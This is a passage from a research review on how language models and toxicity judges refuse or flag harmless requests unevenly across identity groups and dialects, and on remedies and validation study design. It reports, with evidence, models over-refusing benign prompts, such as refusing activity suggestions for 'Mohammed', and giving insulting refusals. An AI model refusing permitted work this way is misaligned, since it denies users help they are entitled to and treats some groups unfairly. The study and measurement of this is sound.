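The XSTest rates, by contrast, may be too low. Every published rate corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of the full set of 450, but only 250 of those prompts are harmless. If the researchers counted refusals of harmless prompts and divided by 450, the true over-refusal rates would be 1.8 times as high, and the rate for Llama-3-8B would be 7.6% instead of 4.2%.

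A name can have the same effect as explicitly mentioning a group. Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024), in *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, gave four Llama models 1,792 harmless prompts built from templates such as "[NAME] got into the plane to". They ran each prompt three times and labelled the 21,504 outputs by hand. The table shows how often each size of Llama 2-Chat refused.

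| Names in the prompt | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 22% | 27% | 40% |
| White American | 2% | 4% | 26% |

The ratio between the groups falls from 11 in the smallest model to about 1.5 in the largest, but the difference falls only from 20 points to 14, so reporting the ratio alone would make the largest model look almost fair.

Some of the refusals were themselves insulting. When the prompt said that Mohammed had just signed up his kids for an activity, the 70B model declined to suggest anything that might "promote harmful or violent behavior", but when the name was John, it suggested an art class. Chehbouni and colleagues counted such replies separately, and they made up another 10% of the 70B model's outputs for Muslim names. The toxicity classifier they ran on all the outputs rated none of them toxic, because the insulting refusals were politely worded.

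Chehbouni and colleagues built their templates around stereotypes, so the refusal gaps they measured are probably wider than in everyday use. The names Mohammed, Khadija and Fatima drew more refusals than Shaheen and Jafar, so a test with one name per group could easily make the gap look larger or smaller than it is.

Some harmless requests contain hateful text, for example when a moderator asks for a politer version of an abusive post. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to remove the toxicity from such posts while keeping their meaning. The models refused between about 3% and 32% of the requests, depending on the model and data set. These figures include partial refusals, where the model rewrote the post but added a moral lecture, so the share of requests that got no help was lower.

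To compare targets, Im and colleagues divided each category's share of refused posts by its share of all posts. This is roughly the category's refusal rate divided by the overall rate. The average ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideology, 0.99 for disability and 0.81 for gender. A model with these ratios and an overall refusal rate of 10% would refuse about 16% of posts about nationality and 8% of posts about gender.

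The refused posts also tended to have higher toxicity scores than the rest, and Im and colleagues didn't compare targets at the same level of toxicity. Posts that attack nationalities may simply be harsher. Correcting for this is difficult because the scores came from a Detoxify model. If that model overrates the toxicity of posts that name certain groups, adjusting for its scores would hide part of the real gap in refusals.

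The results also varied by language. Gemma 2 refused more than 40% of the Spanish posts, while GPT-4o mini refused 0.44% of the Chinese ones. But each language had its own data set, so the difference may be due as much to the posts as to the language.

### The same request from different users

Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, put a short biography of the user before each of more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5. When asked for restricted or illegal information, the model refused female users more often than male users, and Asian-American users more often than users from other ethnic groups. These requests were not harmless, so the result shows that the model was stricter with some groups, but not necessarily that it refused too often.

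The political requests are closer to a test of over-refusal, since asking for an argument for or against gun control is usually legitimate. GPT-3.5 refused requests favouring a conservative position 44% of the time for conservative users and 76% for liberal users. For requests favouring a liberal position, it refused conservatives 68% of the time and liberals 40%. It also seemed to infer users' politics from other details. The more conservative an American football team's real supporters were, the more the refusals for its fans resembled those for conservatives (correlation 0.42).

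ChatGPT wrote the biographies, with only five for each identity. When Li and colleagues compared two sets written for the same ethnic group, refusals of requests for restricted information differed significantly between the sets, so some of the gaps for those requests could come from how the biographies were written. Refusals of political requests did not differ significantly between the sets, which makes the political gaps more reliable.

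Haq and Saldías compared stated identity with dialect, using 2,219 sentence openings from BOLD. Gemma 3 refused users who said "I'm Black" 7.5 percentage points more often than users who said "I'm White". It refused users who said they were Singaporean 1.8 points less often than users who said "I'm White". The other model they tested, Qwen 3, never refused.

Most of Gemma's refusals had little to do with safety. Of the 1,743 that Haq and Saldías counted, only 38 were explicit refusals, and the white biography produced the most of these (15). The other 98% were evasions, such as requests for the full prompt, which are understandable when the prompt is an unfinished sentence. The stated race still changed how often Gemma gave evasive responses, and the Black biography produced the most of the three (630).

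Requests without a biography led to 116 evasions in AAE and 95 in SAE, so there is no evidence that AAE itself reduced refusals, although SAE requests with the Black biography led to far more evasions than either. The dialect test also used the same instruction for every prompt, and its AAE version contained the garbled phrase "hit with a me a quick lil' one-sentence response".

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used better material, about 2,000 real AAE tweets paired with SAE versions written by people. They asked three models to rate each tweet for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. Llama-3.1-8B refused 42% of the AAE prompts and 39% of the SAE ones, often objecting to judging individuals. After the researchers trained the model to give both versions the same ratings, the rates fell to 5.5% and 2.9%.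 The gap narrowed only from about 3 percentage points to 2.6, and AAE prompts were now nearly twice as likely as SAE prompts to be refused. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 almost never refused. Declining to judge someone's intelligence from a tweet is defensible, so these results are weak evidence about refusals of ordinary requests.

The best evidence on newer models comes from *CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which tested how six models, including Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, respond to people in distress. The researchers took 1,307 social media posts, most of them about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and added a sentence such as "I'm gay" or "I'm Christian" at the start. On the suicidal posts, refusal rates differed little overall between marginalised and majority identities, even though the researchers also counted generic reassurance as refusal. But when the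 identity was marginalised, several models more often attributed the distress to hardship linked to that identity, without any support in the post, a difference that counting only refusals would have missed.

### Hateful requests against different groups

Models should ideally refuse 100% of hateful requests, whichever group is targeted, so a low refusal rate for any group is a failure. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B by inserting each of 41 groups into the same 800 requests for hateful or demeaning text. Because the requests were the same for every group, the results need no adjustment for the mix of prompts.

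Among religious groups, all three models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Among nationalities, Mexicans were always among the three most protected groups, while Americans, Canadians and the French were among the least protected. The models generally protected transgender people more than men and women, except for GPT-4o, which showed no significant difference by gender (p = 0.087). When Khorramrouz and Levy combined a highly protected identity with a less protected one, the models usually refused about as often as they did for the highly protected identity alone.

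The rates of full refusal are more reliable than the rates of full compliance and partial refusal, in which the model complied but attached a warning. Compared with human labels, the automatic labels had an F1 of 98.4 for full refusals, but only about 54 for full compliance and 56 for partial refusals. Some texts counted as partial refusals may have been as harmful as those counted as full compliance.

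Al Hasan and Biswas report that models give disabled people weaker protection, but their table doesn't support this as a general finding. On ToxiGen, Airavata gave harmful answers to 9.0% of hateful prompts about mental disability, about twice its overall rate of 4.2%. The other models averaged 0.36% for mental disability and 0.28% for physical disability, compared with 0.34% for all groups and 0.47% for women. These differences are much smaller than the disagreement between the two judges. The table supports a warning about Airavata, and disabled people may still be badly protected from kinds of abuse that ToxiGen doesn't cover.

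Refusals can also depend on both the speaker's identity and the target's. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) varied both in requests for jokes, using 33 identities and five models. Four of the models were more likely to help a fat person joke about skinny people than to help a skinny person joke about fat people. The measured asymmetry was 43.8% for GPT-4o and 27.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but zero for Grok 4. A test that varied only the target would miss this pattern. Some people would call it bias and others a reasonable policy, since jokes about fat people add to an existing stigma.

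### When audits discard refusals

Many fairness audits drop refusals before scoring because the auditors see nothing in them to score. If a model refuses one group's requests more often, dropping the refusals removes that unequal treatment from the data.

Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, show how much a test can miss when it doesn't score refusals. They asked three small models how they would feel about, for example, renting a room to an American or a North Korean with a given mental health condition. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, 2.15 times as many. In a second set, about what action someone should take, it refused 58 prompts about North Koreans and 33 about Americans. Gemma 3 and Mistral refused none, so the finding concerns only Llama 3.1, an older model.

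Including refusals in the score doesn't solve the problem if the scoring tool counts them as unbiased answers. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 requests about group A and 90 of 100 about group B, and 20% of its answers about A and 10% of its answers about B are biased. Counting refusals as unbiased answers lowers these rates to 10% and 9%. The gap nearly disappears, even though the model refuses requests about A five times as often as requests about B.

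Kashif and colleagues found this pattern when they ran two word lists, a toxicity classifier and four language-model judges on the refusals. With Llama 3.1 as judge, the ratio of flag rates for North Koreans and Americans fell from 2.38 to 2.03 in the first set. Only the word list HurtLex showed a larger gap, and that was an accident, because the list includes "can" and the tool split "can't" into "can" and "t". A better judge that still scores one response at a time wouldn't help, because a gap in refusal rates is visible only across many responses.

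Small details can distort a count of refusals. Some of the apostrophes in Llama's responses were curly, so a search for "can't" with a straight apostrophe missed 20 refusals about North Koreans. Without them, the ratio in the second set would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76.

Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias rate of the answers, and counting answers that open with a disclaimer as a third category. In *Position*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) similarly ask auditors to state in every audit how they define a refusal, whether they keep or exclude refusals, and how many each group received.

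### Whether biased judges cause the gaps

None of these studies traced a refusal gap to the judge or data behind a model's training, so the evidence that biased judges cause these gaps is circumstantial. Khorramrouz and Levy say they didn't investigate causes. Al Hasan and Biswas suspect that safety data concentrate on publicly prominent groups, but they acknowledge they can't verify this.

Some evidence fits the idea that biased toxicity classifiers contribute to unequal refusals. Models refuse harmless statements about being Jewish, and Proebsting and colleagues found that moderation systems wrongly flag harmless text about non-Christian religions. Safety training also seems to matter, since Llama 1 refused none of Chehbouni and colleagues' prompts, while the largest Llama 2-Chat refused 44%, including the insulting refusals. Kim and Kim's experiment showed that refusals in the training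 data can teach a model to react to superficial cues. But the same results could appear if people had written too many refusals about certain groups and no automated judge had been involved.

Other results fit less well. Proebsting and colleagues found that mentioning women roughly doubled the odds of a false flag, yet posts about gender were under-represented among the refusals that Im and colleagues counted. Toxicity classifiers penalised African American English heavily in 2019, but the dialect gaps in refusals are small.

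A judge that is oversensitive to a group's name should also make a model more likely to refuse hateful requests against that group. Khorramrouz and Levy's results for Jews and Muslims match this. In Al Hasan and Biswas's data, however, Llama-3.1-8B had both its highest over-refusal rate and one of its highest rates of harmful answers (0.19%) for Jewish people, though a rate this low depends heavily on the judge.

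Several other causes could produce the same gaps:

- People who write example refusals may cover some groups far more than others, or a developer may copy refusals from another model that already has the bias.
- A written policy may deliberately give some groups more protection, which could explain the asymmetry in jokes.
- The model may have learned a stereotype from web text before any safety training. Llama 2 could have picked up a link between "Mohammed" and violence this way, and safety training would then turn the stereotype into a refusal.
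- The model may be trying to please the user, which is Li and colleagues' explanation for the political gaps.

A separate filter around the model could also be responsible, but Khorramrouz and Levy found that changing Gemini's adjustable safety filter made little difference.

Al Hasan and Biswas argue that refusal rates are stable within model families, which would suggest that the later stages of training shape refusals. Their figures support this only weakly. Over-refusal on ToxiGen was 6.6% for Llama 2, 17.1% for Llama 3 and 8.6% for Llama 3.1, and the difference between families was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Even a clear result would not show whether the cause was a biased judge, biased refusal examples or a written policy, because all three act in those later stages.

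A researcher could isolate the judge's effect by adding a third copy of the model to the comparison of correct and biased labels suggested earlier. All three copies would train on the same prompts and differ only in the labels that determine which prompts get a refusal.

| Copy | Labels | What could cause a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Careful human labels under one written policy | The original model, the policy or the choice of prompts |
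| Judge | The judge's own labels | All of these, plus the judge's errors and their uneven spread |
| Even errors | Human labels with as many false alarms and misses as the judge made, spread evenly across groups | The same as for the human labels, plus errors in general |

All three copies would need the same wording for refusals and answers, and the researcher would repeat the training several times to measure random variation. The test would then cover harmless requests about each group, harmless requests in each dialect and hateful requests against each group. Subtracting the gap in the even-errors copy from the gap in the judge copy estimates the effect of the judge's bias. Comparing the judge copy only with the human copy would mix that effect with the effect of more mistakes overall.

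Another copy, trained on human labels made under a different policy, would show how much the policy contributes to the refusal gap. The researcher could also halve or double the bias in the judge's labels to see whether the gap changes too. If the judge copy and the even-errors copy had the same gap, replacing the judge would not help, and the developer would need to fix the policy, the refusal examples or the original model.

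## Reducing the bias without weakening protection

When the bias comes from the judge, a team can change the judge's training data, threshold or written policy, or have people check what it flags. Any of these changes can lower a group's FPR just by making the judge flag less of that group's text, which also lets more abuse through. To avoid this, the change has to make the judge better at telling the group's harmless text from harmful text. To check whether it does, a team has to measure both the FPR and the miss rate for each group before and after the change. Most experiments on these remedies reported only the FPR by group.

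### Adding harmless examples

Developers usually start with the training data because this lets them keep the same model and training method. Adding harmless sentences that contain a word such as "gay" weakens the word's association with toxicity. Jigsaw added such sentences to Perspective's training data, which reduced false alarms but did not eliminate them.

OpenAI trained its moderation service on sentences made from templates, and Proebsting and colleagues tested the service on Jigsaw's template sentences. The service's false positive rate was close to zero or far below average for seven of the nine groups, but 3.59 times the overall rate for LGBT terms and 1.83 times for "straight" and similar terms. About a fifth of the template sentences contain an LGBT term, so those sentences must have produced roughly 70% of the false flags. The training worked for most groups but left the service's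 association between sexual orientation and harm largely in place.

Adding only harmless sentences can also make the classifier miss abuse. If every new sentence with "gay" is harmless, the classifier may start to treat the word as a sign of safety and overlook attacks on gay people. Adding abusive sentences with the same terms reduces this risk. The BNSP AUC, which detects missed abuse in texts about a group, can show whether the problem has occurred. Proebsting and colleagues measured only false alarms, so their results don't show whether OpenAI's training had this effect.

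The mix of safe and unsafe training examples can also affect the false positive rate (FPR). *TWGuard* (2026), which adapts a guard model to a local linguistic context, compared several mixes. Training on the natural, uneven mix gave an FPR of 0.2%, compared with 1.7% for an evenly balanced mix. Every version of the model still caught most harmful text, but these are overall rates, and the overall FPR can fall without improving for every group.

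### Correcting the labels

More examples won't help much if the labels are wrong. Sap and colleagues found that crowdworkers called fewer AAE tweets offensive when they knew the tweets were in AAE, so an obvious remedy is to have people who know the dialect relabel them.

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, used a cheaper substitute to estimate the benefit of better labels. They took AAE tweets labelled toxic and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, rewrite them in white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the rewrite harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 toxic AAE tweets in the collection by Founta and others. A classifier trained on the new labels wrongly flagged 12.7% of harmless AAE tweets, down from 16.8%.

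The classifier's F1 fell from 92.3 to 91.6. Even this small drop is hard to interpret because the test labels have the same bias as the original training labels, so some correct predictions may be counted as errors. A manual check is a better guide to how much protection was lost. Three of the researchers read 50 of the relabelled tweets and, on average, agreed with 84% of the changes. If that rate holds for the rest, the training data now contains about 150 toxic AAE tweets labelled as harmless. The method also only changes labels from toxic to non-toxic, so it can't fix the labels of abusive tweets that the original labellers missed.

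Zhou and colleagues warn against using this method in practice because GPT-3 was probably trained on little AAE and might add toxic language. They recommend human-written pairs and labellers who speak AAE.

A language model used as a labeller may not respond to context as people do. When Kondapally and colleagues told language models which dialect a tweet was in, the models' bias against AAE grew. Those models were rating traits such as intelligence, not toxicity, but the result is a reason to test a labelling prompt before relying on it.

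Kondapally and colleagues had more success with training a model to give both versions of a tweet the rating it had originally given the SAE version. A safety judge trained this way would also carry its mistakes on SAE over to AAE. If it misses a veiled insult in SAE, it will learn to miss the same insult in AAE.

### Hiding the dialect from the classifier

Relabelling works by taking the dialect into account, whereas adversarial training tries to keep the classifier from detecting it. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, built a system with three parts. An encoder turns each tweet into a list of numbers, a classifier uses the numbers to predict toxicity, and an adversary uses the same numbers to guess whether the tweet is in AAE. Training alternates between improving the adversary and adjusting the other two parts to minimise this sum:

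α × (error in predicting toxicity) + (1 − α) × (distance of the adversary's guess from 50%)

The second term is smallest when the adversary can do no better than guess. Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05, which puts most of the weight on hiding the dialect. They trained one system on each of the two tweet collections that Sap and colleagues studied. The table shows how often each system wrongly labelled AAE tweets as offensive or abusive.

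| Training data | Test tweets in AAE | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta and others | Labelled harmless | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Founta and others | Unlabelled, assumed harmless | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| Davidson and others | Labelled harmless | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Davidson and others | Unlabelled, assumed harmless | 23.7% | 24.3% |

The method helped with the first collection but not with the second. In the second collection's test set, 97% of the AAE tweets were labelled toxic. That left only 49 harmless ones, so the rise from 38.3% to 42.6% amounts to about two tweets. The 20,000 unlabelled tweets are a better test, and they show no improvement either.

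Overall accuracy fell by about one percentage point on both collections. Xia and colleagues don't report the miss rate for AAE. For each method, they kept the version with the lowest FPR on a validation set, which favours classifiers that flag less. The lower FPR could therefore have come with more missed abuse.

The adversary could still detect some AAE at the end of training, and when the researchers tried to remove more of the dialect signal, the accuracy of the toxicity predictions collapsed. Removing the signal completely would also have a drawback, because a classifier that can't recognise AAE can't learn that some phrases are harmless when used in AAE.

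### Automatic debiasing

Zhou and colleagues also tested general methods developed for other language tasks. One trains the main classifier alongside a simple one that is given only a suspected cue, such as swear words or the estimated dialect. The main classifier then has to learn what the cue can't explain, and the developer discards the simple one after training. Other methods keep only a third of the training data, such as the examples that are hardest for a classifier. The table compares some of these methods with relabelling. Its last three columns come from tweets whose writers had stated their race.

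| Method | FPR on AAE | White authors' tweets flagged | Black authors' tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% | 1.74 |
| Simple dialect classifier alongside | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% | 1.67 |
| Random third of the data | 16.7% | 8.3% | 13.2% | 1.60 |
| Hardest third of the data | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% | 1.84 |
| Relabelled AAE tweets | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% | 1.53 |

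The method aimed at dialect hardly changed the false positive rate on African American English (AAE), and it reduced the ratio between Black and white authors less than discarding data at random did. Training on the hardest third of the data gave a lower false positive rate on AAE but raised the ratio. Relabelling had the best result on both measures.

The methods did more to reduce false positives on swear words, but one of them appears to have weakened detection. Training alongside a simple classifier that saw only swear words cut the FPR on harmless tweets with swearing from 64.7% to 43.7%. The published accuracy and F1 figures imply that the main classifier then missed roughly 17% of toxic tweets, up from about 6%. Its FPR on harmless tweets that name a minority group also rose, from 10.2% to 14.0%. By the same calculation, training on the hardest third raised the miss rate by only about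 one point.

The experiment provides little evidence about slurs, because the published figures imply that only 14 harmless test tweets contained a slur or a similar term for a minority. The original classifier flagged 12 of them, and the best method still flagged 10.

A team should also train several copies of a classifier before crediting a remedy, because chance alone can change the bias so much that a single retraining could make a useless remedy look very effective. Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, retrained classifiers while changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the examples. They measured the gap between texts that mention religion and texts that don't as the larger of the differences in FPR and TPR. For one large model, this gap ranged from 0.11 to 0.30, while the model's accuracy (averaged over toxic and harmless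 texts) stayed between 79% and 80%.

### A separate threshold for each group

A team that can't retrain the judge can still raise the threshold for the kinds of text that the judge wrongly flags too often. In a hypothetical example, a judge scores 1,000 texts that name a minority group, of which 900 are harmless and 100 attack the group.

| Threshold | Harmless texts flagged | FPR | Attacks missed | Miss rate |
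|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 180 | 20% | 10 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 90 | 10% | 25 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 45 | 5% | 40 | 40% |

Suppose the judge has an FPR of 5% and a miss rate of 10% on all other texts at a threshold of 0.5. Raising the group's threshold to 0.7 gives both kinds of text the same FPR, but the judge then misses four times as much abuse aimed at the group. The trade-off also worsens as the threshold rises. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 prevents six false positives for every extra attack missed, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 prevents only three.

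*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* points out that a higher threshold for a dialect also reduces protection for the people who speak it.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, showed how to choose thresholds that equalise both error rates across groups, which they call equalised odds. The method can require some randomness, such as letting a flagged text through with a fixed probability. It can't make the judge more accurate on the group it handles worst, so equalising the rates means more errors on other texts. In the example, the judge could match the two kinds of text by missing 40% of the abuse in other texts as well, by flagging 20% of other harmless texts, or by settling somewhere in between. Hardt and colleagues consider this useful because the judge's weakness then also affects whoever runs it, which gives them a reason to improve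 it.

Randomness also makes individual decisions hard to defend. *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (2018) notes that under equalised odds a random draw determines whose verdict changes, so two people could post the same sentence and get different results. Equalising only one of the two error rates avoids the random draw.

Baldini and colleagues tried such adjustments on toxicity classifiers. One method reduced the gap from 0.18 to 0.08 for texts that mention religion and from 0.10 to 0.05 for texts that mention gender, but the gap for LGBT people stayed at 0.15. In the best case, halving the gap lowered accuracy by about 2%. Because the gap combines differences in FPR and TPR, it doesn't show how much more abuse the classifiers missed. The researchers also did not check how adjusting for one group affected others.

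These methods require identifying the group before choosing a threshold. When a text is about a group, its wording usually shows which one. For dialect, the judge would need an estimate of how each person writes. Anyone who learned of the rule could also imitate the dialect to get abuse past the higher threshold.

### Equal error rates or equally reliable flags

A team might want the judge to have the same error rates for every group and also want a flag to be equally likely to be correct whichever group it concerns. In general it can't have both if harmful text is more common in one group's texts than in another's. That share is the base rate, b, and it affects how reliable a flag is:

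share of flags that are correct = (TPR × b) ÷ (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b))

The table applies this formula to a judge with a TPR of 80%, using the base rates in Jigsaw's set of 1.8 million comments.

| | Comments in general | Comments that mention gay or lesbian people |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 8% | 28% |
| FPR, if error rates are equal | 5% | 5% |
| Correct flags, if error rates are equal | 58% | 86% |
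| FPR, if flags are equally reliable | 5% | 22% |
| Correct flags, if flags are equally reliable | 58% | 58% |

If the judge has equal error rates on both sets of comments, its flags are more reliable for comments about gay people because a much larger share of those comments is abusive. To make its flags equally reliable while catching the same share of abuse in each set, the judge would have to flag harmless comments about gay people more than four times as often as other harmless comments.

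*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) states the general result and its two exceptions, which are equal base rates and a judge that perfectly separates harmful from harmless text. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) analyses the same conflict for scores. It also shows that if two groups have the same average score on harmful texts and the same average score on harmless texts, their overall averages can match only when their base rates are equal. Using one threshold for everybody doesn't avoid the problem. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) proves that this can leave one group's flags less reliable than another's, even when a given score means the same probability of harm in every group.

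*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues from this conflict that equal FPRs are the wrong measure of fairness. Its main case is COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The argument is weaker for comments about a group, because the high base rate there comes mainly from other people attacking the group. A gay person who posts about their own wedding should not lose the post more often because strangers write abuse about gay people. But moderators have good reason to care how reliable the flags are, because false flags waste their time.

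For dialects, the base rate is uncertain. If labellers mistake AAE for abuse, the labels will show a difference in base rates that may not exist, and a team could use that difference to justify the bias it set out to remove.

### Writing the exception into the policy

Guard models and general-purpose language models are easier to adjust because a team can change the written policy without retraining the model. Chance and Chang tried this with reclaimed slurs, using the same posts as in their main audit. When they added a statement to ShieldGemma's hate-speech policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, the model's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64.

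F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. Here, precision is the share of the judge's "reclaimed" labels that were correct, and recall is the share of reclaimed posts that it recognised. About 59% of these posts were reclaimed, so a judge that never flagged anything would have a precision of 0.59, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.74, which is higher than ShieldGemma's improved score.

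The new sentence lowered ShieldGemma's estimate of the probability that a post broke the policy by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the model did not get better at separating the two and became more likely to miss real abuse. Because the estimate fell more for reclaimed uses, the model may have become slightly better at separating them, and comparing the AUC before and after could show whether it did.

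For the models that gave written answers, Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. The definitions raised F1 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's omni-moderation but lowered it for Llama 3.1 and WildLlama. This method could not steer Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard.

The models' explanations don't reliably show whether a new policy works. The word "reclamatory", which was in the longer prompt but not the original, became the most distinctive word in explanations of why an n-word post was *derogatory*. The models used the policy's vocabulary but may not have applied its distinction. Kondapally and colleagues also found that the results of asking models to avoid dialect bias varied with the prompt's wording and between runs. A team that edits its policy should therefore rerun its tests for both false alarms and misses several times.

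### Letting the judge hear the speaker

A voice chat classifier can use tone as well as words. Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, compared four classifiers on 1,954 short clips in English and Spanish. Two were versions of MuTox, a classifier trained on speech and text. One received the audio and a transcript, and the other received only the transcript.

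The transcript-only version had a higher false positive rate (FPR) on clips that mentioned a social group than on other clips, while the version with audio had a lower one. Correcting the transcripts by hand hardly changed the FPR of the text-based classifiers on clips that mentioned a group, so transcription errors were not the main cause of the higher rate.

However, the version with audio had the lowest F1 of the four classifiers. Its precision was higher than the transcript-only version's, so its lower F1 means that it caught less of the toxic speech. Some of its advantage in false alarms may come from flagging less. A classifier can also have a low FPR without audio. Detoxify, which reads only text, had a low rate that fell further when a clip mentioned a group. The transcript-only version of MuTox may have done badly partly because its training had led it to rely on audio. Bell and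 colleagues call speech data "no panacea" and did no significance tests, so their result is a good reason to try audio but doesn't prove that it works.

### Sending flags to people

Human review can reduce false alarms without raising the miss rate, because the threshold can stay low while people restore the harmless texts. In the threshold example, reviewers who made no mistakes would restore all 180 wrongly flagged texts at a threshold of 0.5, and the judge would still miss only 10% of the attacks. The main drawbacks are labour and delay. Harmless texts that name the group would also wait for a reviewer four times as often as other harmless texts.

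Reviewers make mistakes. Bell and colleagues had three annotators judge each clip, spending about 30 to 45 seconds on it. The annotators were researchers on the project and had detailed guidelines, but all three agreed on toxicity for only 66% of the clips. After discussion, they still disagreed on only eight clips and agreed that another 40 were impossible to decide. A single reviewer working quickly would have decided many of these clips without any discussion. At the same pace, one person would need 2 to 3.5 hours to read the 270 texts flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

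Reviewers who don't know a dialect can also make the same mistake as the judge, so they need to see the conversation around a post and have some training in the dialect. They should also read a random sample of unflagged texts, because otherwise nobody will find the toxic ones the judge missed.

Proebsting and colleagues consider human review impractical for chatbots because filtering has to happen before the user sees the answer. They also warn that moderation jobs can damage workers' mental health. They suggest instead giving users some control over the filter through personal settings.

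### Which error to put first

Most of these remedies reduce one kind of error but increase the other, so people who agree on the evidence can still want different thresholds.

The argument for prioritizing abuse detection is based on the harm done when moderation fails. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites an independent assessment, commissioned by Facebook, which found that the company had done too little before 2018 to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. It also cites a 2023 Amnesty International report that Meta's moderation failed to respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia. Heavy abuse that moderation misses can also silence members of a group by driving them off a platform.

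Proebsting and colleagues accept that developers have good reasons to filter too much, but they worry more about wrongful silencing. Safety research and public pressure focus on harmful text that gets through, and far fewer people check what the filters remove. If a filter blocks a story about a Muslim family while it is being written, readers won't know it is missing.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* rejects the choice between the two errors and argues that both come from judging a message by its words instead of by what it does. Its clearest example is the sentence "don't tell your mum about our chats". An unknown adult who sends this to a 13-year-old may be grooming the child, while an older sibling may be planning a surprise present. Because the words are identical, no threshold on them can separate the two cases. A judge that was also given information about who was writing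 to whom could avoid both errors.

This diagnosis fits much of the evidence, including the high scores for harmless sentences with "gay" and the low scores for politely worded hate. More training data alone may not solve the problem, since the best-documented dialect penalty affects a variety of English, the language with the most data. The proposed solution is much less certain. The paper's test in eleven languages shows that existing systems fall short, but it doesn't show that a system built to recognise behaviour would do better, and researchers have not yet built the tests for grooming or scams that could show this. Such a system would also have to read more of people's private conversations, and someone would still have to decide which behaviour counts as harmful. Two of the paper's three authors work for Tuteliq, which builds moderation systems and so has a commercial interest in the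 question.

A team running a judge today still has to choose a threshold. It can set the threshold by type of harm instead of by group. Threats and grooming, where a miss could lead to a death, would get a low threshold and human review, while rudeness, where a miss does little harm, would get a high one. The same rule would then apply to everyone, and fewer people would lose harmless posts because a judge scores their dialect as rude.

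## Planning, sizing and reporting a validation study

A threshold set by type of harm can still produce very different error rates for different groups, and developers rarely publish those rates. A team therefore has to measure them in a validation study, which tests the judge on cases that people have labelled. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* sets out an eight-point protocol for such studies and treats the gap between the best- and worst-served language communities as a main result. Most of its advice also applies to groups that a text mentions.

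### Defining the harm and the groups

The team should first write down what the judge is meant to detect and for which users, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a flag is an error. Hartmann and colleagues cite a comparison of Perspective's scores with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. Perspective's F1 was only 0.33, even at the best possible threshold. Jigsaw built Perspective to find comments that drive people out of a discussion, so the result shows how badly a judge can do at a task it was not designed for.

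The definition should settle disputed cases in advance, such as profanity, reclaimed slurs and posts that quote abuse to condemn it. It should also state whether "group" means the people who wrote the texts or the people the texts mention.

The team should list the groups before it sees any results. If it tests 40 groups and reports only the one with the highest FPR, part of that high rate will be due to chance.

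### Recruiting annotators

The protocol calls for native speakers from each community to write, or at least check, every case. Machine-translated cases alone aren't enough because they test a judge on translated text, which differs from how people speak.

Recruiters should look for annotators who know the dialect, not only those who share an identity with its speakers. Recruiting through several routes also helps, because annotators from one profession or age group may all miss the same things. Each annotator should label alone, with exactly the same information the judge receives.

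Several people should label each case, but a larger panel won't settle a real disagreement. Suppose 60% of a community considers a post harmless. A random panel of three would still vote "harmful" about 35% of the time, a panel of five about 32%, and a panel of 15 about 21%. It is better to set a minimum level of agreement in advance, such as 80%, and report cases below it separately as contested.

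The published study should explain who the annotators were, how they relate to the community and how the team handled disagreements. Hartmann and colleagues warn that publishing annotators' details can put people at risk, especially in groups that already face abuse. Reporting totals for the whole panel is usually enough.

### Writing the cases

Each harmful case needs a harmless counterpart that shares as much of its wording as possible. For example, the protocol pairs a slur used as an attack with the same slur used in solidarity, and a request from a stranger with the same request from a parent. Only the context differs in the second pair, so the judge has to receive it.

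A test for dialect bias needs both cases in both dialects, which makes four texts: harmful AAE, harmful SAE, harmless AAE and harmless SAE.

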